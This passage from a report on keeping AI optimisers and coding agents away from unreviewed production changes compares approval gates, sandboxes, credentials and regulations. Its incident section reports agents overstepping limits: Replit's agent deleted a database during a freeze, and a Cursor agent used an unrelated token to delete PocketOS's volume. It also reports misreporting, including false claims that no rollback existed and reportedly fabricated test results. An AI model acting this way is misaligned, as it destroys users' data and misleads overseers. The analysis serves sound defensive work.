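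Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison between approving every request and approval by risk. Suppose the shop's AI tools send one engineer 200 requests in a session, and she catches 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 and 5% after that. She then catches 8% overall if the dangerous requests are evenly spread. If a risk rule sends her only 20 requests, she catches 17% of the dangerous ones among them. Approval by risk therefore catches more if the rule sends her more than about 47% of all the dangerous requests (8 ÷ 17), even if nothing stops the others. An attentive engineer would catch more under either system, but the comparison favours approval by risk unless the rule misses too many dangerous requests or she hardly tires.

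Developers already seem to work this way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at open-source projects that merge some changes without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of the test changes written by AI agents, but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rate varied only from 8% to 14%.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode also sorts actions. It allows read-only tools and edits inside the project, which version control can reverse. A classifier checks everything else, including commands and web requests. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented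 to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow: how serious the consequences are, whether the action is reversible, how urgent it is, how easily someone can verify it, and whether an attacker could influence it. The shop might apply them like this:

| Change | Main considerations | Route |
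|---|---|---|
| Two more workers for the photo queue | Minor, reversible, within approved limits | Automatic |
| Fewer workers while the payment provider is struggling | Urgent, reversible | Automatic within approved limits, then tell the engineer |
| Shorter cache lifetime for the job queue | Affects other systems, reversible | Engineer, then canary |
| New code for handling refunds | Possible permanent loss, hard to verify | Two people, then a long canary |

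The search must not choose the review route for a change, because it could label a dangerous change as minor. The route must also depend on what has already happened, since a series of minor changes can add up to a major one. Parkinson and colleagues note that approval systems rarely consider how much authority an agent already holds or how often it has asked for more.

Any risk rule will sometimes send a dangerous change through the automatic route, where no person sees it. The shop can estimate how often this happens by having an engineer read a random sample of the automatic changes each week. If the sample includes a change that should have gone to a person, the head of operations can tighten the rule and use the audit trail to find other changes that took the same route.

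## How deployed optimisers divide search from release

A review gate only works if the search has no way around it. Five questions help to establish whether a real system meets that condition:

- Where does the evaluator score candidates?
- Under which identity does the search run?
- Who releases the winner?
- What limits apply to a live change?
- What does the system record?

Most of the published answers come from the organisations that built the systems, and they cover performance gains in far more detail than permissions.

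### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

Google uses a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, Borg can't give it more work, so those processors stay idle. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to find a rule for assigning jobs that wastes less capacity. The search started from the rule then in production and scored candidates in a simulator, using records of past workloads and machines.

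The winning rule is one short formula. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. Then:

priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg favours the machine with the highest priority, though it also weighs other objectives. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. Machine A has 8 cores and 32 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the priority is −3. Machine B has 5 cores and 160 GB free, so c is 0.8, m is 0.1 and the priority is about −9. A has the higher priority, and it would still have room for a second job of the same size. Placing the job on B would leave 144 GB of memory free but only one core.

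The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found to be available and able to run the job. A bad formula could therefore waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine that was too small. Borg enforces this limit, so it holds even if the simulator is inaccurate.

Before release, the team tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the production rule, and Google then installed it across all its data centres. Measurements after the release agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. That agreement is evidence about both the simulator and the rule. However, Google measured its own result, and the paper doesn't report who approved the release or whether it happened in stages.

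Google could instead have used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to make such decisions by trial and error. Novikov and colleagues preferred code because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer who reads the formula can see that it divides by m, ask what happens to a job that requests no memory, and test that case. A neural network might fail on the same job, but an engineer reading its weights probably wouldn't think to test it. This advantage shrinks as programs grow, and AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines.

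The team used different checks for three other changes to Google's systems:

| Change | Check | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for splitting up large matrix multiplications | Tests on half of the collected input sizes, which the search had not used | 23% faster on average; Google put it into production |
| Circuit in an AI chip | Chip designers validated it | Removed unnecessary parts; Google included it in a forthcoming chip |
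| Low-level code for running a language model | Comparison with the original on random inputs, then human experts confirmed it for all possible inputs | Main part 32% faster |

Human validation makes particular sense for the circuit because nobody can edit it once the chip is made, whereas Google can replace a bad scheduling rule in its data centres.

### AlphaEvolve on customers' machines

Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes how the customer's software requests a candidate program from Google's service, runs it through an evaluator on a machine the customer chooses, and sends back the score. The service therefore doesn't need a credential for the customer's production systems. But the customer's machine runs code that a language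 model has just written, and unless the customer isolates that code, it can do whatever the evaluator's account can do.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested candidates directly on its Frontier supercomputer because it wanted faster code for that machine's processors. Tests on important hardware aren't live changes as long as the account running them can't alter other people's work.

One of Google Cloud's introductory examples scores candidates with Python's `exec()`, which runs the candidate inside the evaluator's process. This carries little risk for a circle-packing puzzle on a machine with no valuable credentials. But in its instructions for using AlphaEvolve through a coding assistant, Google Cloud tells developers to sign in with `gcloud auth application-default login`. That command saves a credential for the developer's own account in a file that Google's software libraries find automatically.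 If the developer can deploy to production, the assistant and any candidate that can read the file may be able to as well. The instructions don't include an explanation of what the login permits.

A customer can avoid this by giving the search its own identity, as the shop does. Another Google Cloud example runs the evaluator in a container on a separate cloud service and sets up permissions for it. The coding assistant also needs its own account, one that can call AlphaEvolve but can't deploy anything.

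Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius outline four steps for customers: define the problem, measure candidates, optimise, and apply the result "directly into your production workloads and infrastructure". The outline has no separate step for review. JetBrains says its engineers still decide whether to release a change, but this is the company's own practice and the product doesn't enforce it. JetBrains doesn't say whether the credential used by the search would let the search release a change without the engineers.

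The announcement presents sixteen organisations' results, mostly in their own words. Coolblue, an online retailer, reports that 200 rounds of search reduced the error in its sales forecasts by more than 5%. Its evaluator heavily penalised forecasts that were too low, because Coolblue uses the forecasts to decide how much stock to buy. FM Logistic reports a 10.4% improvement in its warehouse routes. These gains may be real, but Google chose which customers to present. The list therefore can't show how often AlphaEvolve fails to help, and the results in it are subject to the optimiser's curse.

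### Production code without a reported release

*CodeEvolve* (Borra, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Salesforce, a business software company, that searches for faster versions of existing code. (An unrelated open-source tool has the same name.) The system uses measurements from production or test systems to find functions that take a lot of time or run very often. The LLM can read the surrounding code but can rewrite only one marked function or block. Candidate rewrites then go through compilation, unit tests, speed tests, automated code analysis and review by an LLM. The speed tests replay real production traffic in a sandbox.

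The average speedup across seven functions was 15.22 times, but one function accounts for most of it. That function became about 90 times faster because the search replaced a slow list lookup. The other six averaged 2.7 times, and the median for all seven was 1.85 times. These figures apply to individual functions, so the whole application would speed up by much less.

In a separate test on Apex, Salesforce's programming language, Borra and colleagues compared the full system with the open-source search it was built on. About 8 in 20 programs passed every unit test with the open-source search, compared with 19.5 in 20 with the full system. Part of the improvement came from a repair step, in which the LLM is given the errors and tries again, so those tests couldn't also serve as an independent review gate.

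Borra and colleagues don't report releasing any of the winners, and they list human review among the topics for future work. Their results therefore support the search and the sandbox but provide no evidence about a release process.

### Cooling controls that act every few minutes

Some optimisers must act too often for a person to approve each change. Google's data-centre cooling is an early example. In 2016, software from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommended cooling settings, and operators decided whether to use them. By 2018 the software was applying the settings itself, according to DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, the software read thousands of sensors, used neural networks to predict the effect of possible settings, and chose those expected to use the least energy within the safety limits.

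The software discarded actions when it had low confidence in its predictions. It checked the rest against limits that the operators had set, and the data centre's local control system checked them again before carrying them out. The permitted range was deliberately narrower than the equipment could handle, which gave up some savings for safety. Operators could switch back to the ordinary controls at any time.

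DeepMind reported that energy savings rose from 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months. A later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reported savings of about 9% and 13% in live trials at two other sites. The sites and baselines differed, so the lower figures don't mean the method had become worse. Both sets of results come from organisations that helped build the systems.

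Google's two systems rely on different safeguards because engineers could usefully read the scheduling rule but not the cooling networks. They could review the rule once, before installing it, but the local control system had to check every action from the networks.

### Autopoiesis: new code without a human gate

Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOPOIESIS*, combine continuous operation with code that changes while the system runs. Their system manages the graphics processors that run language models for users. Its policy consists of two functions, one that decides when to reorganise the processors and one that decides how. An LLM keeps rewriting both:

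1. The live system records recent requests and available processors, and sends this history to the search.
2. The LLM writes new versions of the two functions, and a simulator replays the history with each version.
3. The evaluator adds up the time spent working under an outdated plan, reorganising, and working under the new plan. A lower total is better.
4. When the search finds a better policy, it saves the code in a shared location, and the live system loads it at its next regular check.

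In one example, the original policy takes 44.8 seconds in total. A new version reorganises the processors five times instead of twice, but makes smaller changes each time, which cuts the total to 33.5 seconds.

The paper's main text describes no human approval, canary release or rollback between the third and fourth steps. Two time limits stop searches and candidates that run too long, but don't restrict what an accepted policy does to users. Switching the system on therefore amounts to approving "the best candidate" in advance.

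An engineer would also struggle to review each new policy, because a search can produce new code every few minutes. Jiang and colleagues report that a search settles on an answer in less than ten minutes. Starting from the previous winners usually shortens this, by 79% on average, which would cut a ten-minute search to about two minutes.

In the researchers' own measurements, a policy tuned for steady traffic lost 40% of its throughput during sudden bursts, and one tuned for bursts lost 35% in steady periods. A release could therefore go wrong if the recent history covers a quiet spell and the search installs a steady-traffic policy just before a burst. The next search could correct this, but users would wait in the meantime. The score also counts only total time, so it could improve while a few users wait much longer.

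Jiang and colleagues tested Autopoiesis by replaying sampled workloads, with artificial fluctuations added, on clusters of up to 64 processors. They don't report a test with live users. Autopoiesis finished 34% sooner on average than three existing systems, and 53% sooner in the best case. These results are good evidence that changing the policy can save time under such conditions, but they are no evidence that automatic release is safe, because the tests measured the same quantity that the search was trying to reduce.

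Operators could borrow an idea from the cooling system to keep the benefit without a person approving every version. They could set limits outside the code that the LLM rewrites, such as a maximum number of reorganisations per hour and a maximum wait for any user. If a new policy broke either limit, the live system would return to a policy that people had reviewed.

### PegasusAI Studio: asking before every submission

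PegasusAI Studio lets scientists use AI coding agents to build and run large computations on shared computers. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe three levels of autonomy:

- At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes.
- At "approve", the default, it can edit files in the user's project without asking, but needs confirmation for riskier actions.
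- At "autopilot", it would act without confirmation.

The agent must always get confirmation before submitting a computation or writing to files outside the project and data folders, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The restriction on writing files prevents the agent from editing its own permission settings.

The developers have not moved any type of action to autopilot. The platform records whether a failed computation succeeds after the agent's help and asks the user whether the suggestion fixed it. The developers want to use these records to learn which actions tend to succeed without human correction, but had not collected any feedback when they wrote the paper. Keeping all actions off autopilot until they have that evidence seems reasonable.

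User confirmation need not take long. In one case, a computation that reconstructs images of a black hole failed twice because software packages were missing. The agent found the cause, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and submitted the work again. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure. Thareja and colleagues present this as a demonstration that the controls work as designed. They had no comparison group, so the case doesn't show how much time the agent saved or how carefully users read the approval requests.

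The agent runs under the user's identity and submits jobs with the user's credential. This stops it from doing anything the user couldn't do, and lets the computing centre charge the work to the right person. But the job scheduler records the agent's jobs as the user's, which is the problem Oswal and Cadeddu warned about. The platform keeps conversation text and the agent's commands only for users who agree to it. For everyone else, it may be hard to establish later whether the person or the agent submitted a job.

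The confirmation step also depends on the agent software's permission settings. The scheduler accepts any job that carries the user's credential and doesn't check whether anyone confirmed it. If the agent software failed to recognise a command as a submission, the job could run without confirmation. A separate execution service that held the credential and required a recorded approval would prevent this. It would also add a component to a platform whose developers chose to leave the existing scheduler unchanged.

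### The answers side by side

| System | Where the evaluator scores candidates | Identity of the search | Who releases | Limits on live effects | Records described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve for Google's scheduler | Simulator | Not stated | Google's team | Only ranks machines that can run the job | Capacity recovered after release |
| AlphaEvolve as a product | Machine of the customer's choice | With the coding assistant, the developer's own login | Customer | Set by the customer | Candidates and scores |
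| CodeEvolve at Salesforce | Sandbox with replayed traffic | Not stated | No release reported | Search may edit only marked code | Candidates and scores |
| Autopoiesis | Simulator with replayed history | Not stated | The search software | None on an accepted policy in the main text | Recent workloads and processors |
| PegasusAI Studio | No scoring; the agent proposes jobs | The user's own | User confirms each submission | The user's own permissions | Jobs under the user's name |

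All four searches score candidates away from live users, or let the customer do so. The descriptions are much less complete about the identity each search runs under. Companies may have security reasons not to publish this, so its absence doesn't mean a system has poor controls. But without it, outsiders can't tell whether the search is unable to release a change or merely isn't supposed to.

Surveys cover more organisations in less detail. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study by university and industry researchers, surveyed 306 practitioners and examined 20 cases through interviews. It found that 68% of production agents carried out at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, so people still seem to be closely involved in most of these systems. However, the answers are self-reported, and a person who intervenes after ten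 steps may be answering a question rather than approving a release. The survey also covered agents in general, and automated optimisers are only a small part of that group.

### Trading rules as a precedent

Financial regulators have required firms to separate testing from release for years, because a faulty trading program can lose a fortune in minutes. In the EU, Regulation 2017/589 has applied to investment firms that use trading algorithms since January 2018. It deals with four of the five questions directly:

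- Firms must test algorithms in an environment separate from production.
- A person chosen by senior management must authorise the deployment or substantial update of an algorithm.
- Firms must set limits before deployment, for example on the number and value of orders, and must be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once.
- For each material change to the software, they must record when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it.

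The regulation also requires the system to disable a strategy after a set number of repeated automatic executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The shop could use a similar rule to stop a series of small changes to its number of workers from adding up to a large one.

A person authorises the trading algorithm and its limits rather than each order, as with the shop's approved range of worker numbers. This arrangement would poorly suit a search that rewrote the trading strategy every ten minutes, as Autopoiesis rewrites its policies, because each rewrite could count as a substantial update and require a new authorisation.

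The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, places a check between the trading program and the exchange. A broker that gives customers access to an exchange must automatically block orders that exceed preset credit limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, with narrow exceptions, so a customer's algorithm can't bypass or loosen them. The broker's chief executive must also certify each year that the checks comply with the rule.

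The broker's controls resemble the shop's execution service, but orders are easier to check than software changes. An exchange receives orders in a standard format, with a price and a quantity that a program can instantly compare with a limit. A software change has no such standard measure of size, and a one-line edit may do more damage than a thousand-line one. Trading firms can also fail despite the rules. The market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital's software went wrong in 2012.

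## Incident reports of damage by automated systems

Knight Capital's failure in 2012 shows what can happen when a program repeats a live action and nothing limits the total, although it involved no AI or automated search. More recent reports describe AI coding agents that deleted data or took a service offline. Much of this evidence comes from companies that lost data or sold the tools involved, so the source of each claim matters.

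### Knight Capital's unlimited orders

Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. SMARS still contained Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

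The failure itself took five steps:

1. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on SMARS's eight servers, a few at a time, for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg.
2. A technician missed the eighth server. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.
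3. On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
4. When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges after it had filled the customers' orders.
5. While SMARS continued to trade, staff looked for the cause and removed the new code from the seven working servers. New orders then switched on Power Peg there too.

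In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The SEC found that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the incident, as could a procedure for monitoring the emails. Those controls address this particular mistake, while a limit on total orders would have worked whatever the cause, so it is more useful for a search whose next mistake nobody can predict. SMARS did not compare the orders leaving it with the orders entering it. With such a check, Knight could have stopped Power Peg soon after it overfilled its first order. An idempotency key would not have helped, because each of the millions of orders was a new request, not a retry.

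Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected trades matching no open customer order, but it had not connected this limit to the router. If the unwanted positions had grown evenly to their final total of $6.65 billion, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Senior staff saw the positions build up on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

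Staged release and rollback also failed as safeguards. Knight had released the code in stages, but this didn't reveal the fault, probably because the exchange's programme hadn't opened yet and no order used the new code. Rolling back the code then spread the fault because the old version was no longer safe to run with the new orders. The shop's execution service should check that the old settings still work under present conditions before it restores them.

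Knight also had an earlier warning about mixing test and live systems. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test to generate price quotes when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system responsible but, according to the SEC, didn't broadly consider whether other systems could also send faulty orders.

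### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from a conversation with the user. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He began blogging about the experiment on 12 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the application's entire database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records.

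Both sides agree that the deletion happened. SFist (2025) quotes a post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he said "should never be possible". Most of the other details come from Lemkin. He says he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and SaaStr reports eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page uses "reportedly" for the deletion and for a further claim that the agent produced fake data and fabricated test results.

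The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce one. The development and live versions of the application also shared a single database, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The agent could therefore reach the live data without finding another credential or bypassing a check.

After the deletion, the agent wrongly stated that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. He told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's claim had he known what he had since learned. SaaStr adds that the agent couldn't read Replit's internal documentation on backups, which may explain the error. Staff should take recovery instructions from a tested procedure,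 not from the program that caused the damage.

Separate databases with separate credentials would have stopped this deletion even if the agent had ignored every instruction. Within days, Replit announced automatic separation, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. This mode would let a user continue a conversation during a freeze, but SaaStr doubts that it enforces the freeze.

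The separation still lets some of the agent's changes through. Replit's documentation from 2026 explains that the agent can edit the development database and that a published application has its own production database. When the user publishes, Replit copies structural changes from the development database to the production database, including the removal of columns and tables. If the agent removes a column of customers' phone numbers in development, where the column holds only test data, and the user publishes without noticing, the real phone numbers will presumably be deleted too. Publishing is therefore a review step that protects the data only if the user reads what will change. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers can restore a production database to an earlier point within the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan.

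### The Kiro outage and Amazon's rebuttal

In early 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding tool had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that the AI tools had operator-level permissions and that AWS did not require peer review at the time.

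Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. It said the event affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration. It told CRN that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action, and that users configure which actions it may take (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*).

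The two sides also disagree about a second outage. Amazon called the claim that another event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in another part of Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Amazon doesn't deny that its engineers were using Kiro, and the newspaper's sources don't deny that Kiro had too much access. For someone designing a system, Amazon's acknowledgment that a role had permissions it shouldn't have had is more useful than deciding whether to blame user error or AI error. Least privilege would have prevented the outage if the role didn't need to delete that environment. If it did, requiring a second person's approval might have prevented the outage. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

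Amazon's comparison with other tools is right about permissions, since a badly configured role is dangerous whoever uses it. But neither side has published evidence on how often an AI agent would choose to delete an environment that an engineer would have repaired.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages in Amazon's online shop. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents it had reviewed was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. A week later, Fortune (2026) relayed reports by CNBC and the Financial Times that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone removed the reference before the document was discussed at a meeting. Amazon said that, in the AI-related incident, its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. If that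 is correct, the missing control was a limit on how much one change could affect.

### PocketOS and the domain token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, replied within days in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

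Crane describes the following sequence:

1. A coding agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where staff test changes before release. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.
2. It ran into a mismatch between credentials and set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, a credential for sending commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
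4. It sent one `volumeDelete` request with the token. Railway asked for no confirmation and deleted the production volume at once. Crane says this took nine seconds.
5. The backups attached to the volume disappeared with it.

Railway confirms the parts it could observe. Abdelwahab writes that the agent used a token stored on the customer's machine, that the request was properly authenticated and that the deletion ran immediately. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

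The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, so the rental companies opened on Saturday without any record of bookings made since then. He restored that backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the missing data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both Crane and Railway had confirmed the recovery.

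Their accounts differ on three points:

| | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Token permissions | Every token gives full control, and Railway offers no narrower kind | Narrower tokens existed, but Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose |
| Backups | On the same volume, so Railway deleted them too | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies at another site |
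| Recovery | No answer after more than 30 hours | Complete |

The recovery supports Railway's claim that copies had survived. But Crane had good reason to think they hadn't, since he could no longer see any recent backups and Railway had written in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Their accounts of recovery differ mostly because Crane wrote his before Railway had restored anything.

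Railway's correction only partly addresses permissions. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes are limited to one workspace, project or environment, but not to particular operations. A token for managing the live application's domains might therefore still have been able to delete the live database. Abdelwahab mentions detailed permissions only for OAuth, which Railway intends for outside applications that act for a user. Crane asks for tokens that are also limited by operation, and such a token would have made the deletion impossible.

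Several controls would have prevented or reduced the damage. The simplest was to keep every credential that worked on production off the machine where the agent ran. If a token had to be there, one that could change only domains could not have deleted a volume. Requiring separate approval would have let somebody refuse the request. Crane suggests confirming deletions by text message or email, which would work only if the agent couldn't read the messages.

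PocketOS had relied on instructions instead. According to Crane, its project rules and Cursor's instructions both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands without permission. He concludes that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing". Lemkin's eleven warnings support this conclusion.

### Railway's 48-hour delay

Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API and now also delays the deletion of backups. The difference between deleting through the API and through the website was already known. In *Postgress volume lost (2026)*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to the website.

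Delayed deletion would have made the PocketOS incident far less serious, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. It would help a company that closes at weekends less, because a deletion at five on Friday afternoon would become final before anyone returned to work.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which gives an agent short-lived tokens, a fixed list of tools and access only to projects the user has selected. He claims that the fixed list makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but a permitted tool can still do harm with the wrong arguments, as `set_retry_limit` does with the value zero. The server also doesn't prevent an agent from bypassing it. The PocketOS agent reached the API directly, and another agent with a powerful token and the ability to run commands could do the same. The delay is a better protection because Railway now applies it to every deletion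 request, however the request is made.

### What an agent's "confession" is worth

Crane later asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this reply as an admission on the record. Lemkin's agent similarly wrote that it had "panicked" after getting empty results from the database.

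Neither reply is good evidence of why the agent acted. A language model produces such an explanation by continuing the conversation, which by then includes an angry question and the news that the data is gone. It could produce an equally fluent one if the real cause were different. The Replit agent's replies also included the false claim that nobody could recover the data, so its statements about its own actions had proved unreliable.

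Parts of a confession can still be useful leads. Staff can check the rules it mentions against the configuration files, as Crane did, and the deletion it describes against the host's log. To test the claim that the agent guessed, they would need a record of every file it read and every command it ran before the request. That would show whether it had checked which environment the volume belonged to. Abdelwahab has no better evidence for his own explanation, that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step".

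The choice of controls doesn't depend on why the agent deleted the database. A token without permission to delete volumes would have protected it whether the agent guessed, misread an identifier or followed a hidden instruction.

### Limits of incident reports

Most of the recent reports are about coding agents working on a single task, and none of these cases involved an evaluator that scored candidates and a program that installed the winner. The reports still support separate credentials and limits for automated search, because the production system can reject a harmful request whatever produced it. They don't show how often a search would send such a request.

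In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had posted publicly against its instructions. In the same month, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Which incidents become public depends heavily on who reports them. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within a week, according to Leib, while the earlier thread about a volume deleted through the same API had one reply. Amazon said that no customer had contacted it about the December outage, and outsiders learned of Kiro's part in it from unnamed employees. Companies rarely announce that an agent with production access finished its work without incident, or that a permission check blocked a deletion.

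Public incident databases have the same problems and can add others. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) states as fact that AI-assisted code changes caused severe outages in Amazon's online shop and AWS. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause and says AWS was not involved in the shop's outages. Anyone counting database entries would treat this disputed explanation as established.

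Hindsight also makes controls look more reliable than they are. Once people know the cause, they can easily name a check that would have caught it. The reports don't show how often the same check fails elsewhere, or how much legitimate work it delays. Knight had several controls against faulty orders, but they acted before orders reached SMARS, where the fault was.

No one can calculate a failure rate from these reports either, because they don't show how many incidents went unpublished or how many tasks agents completed. Suppose ten deletions by agents become public in a year. If those were all the deletions, and agents with production access completed ten million tasks, the rate would be one in a million. If only a tenth of deletions became public, and agents completed one million tasks, the rate would be one in 10,000.
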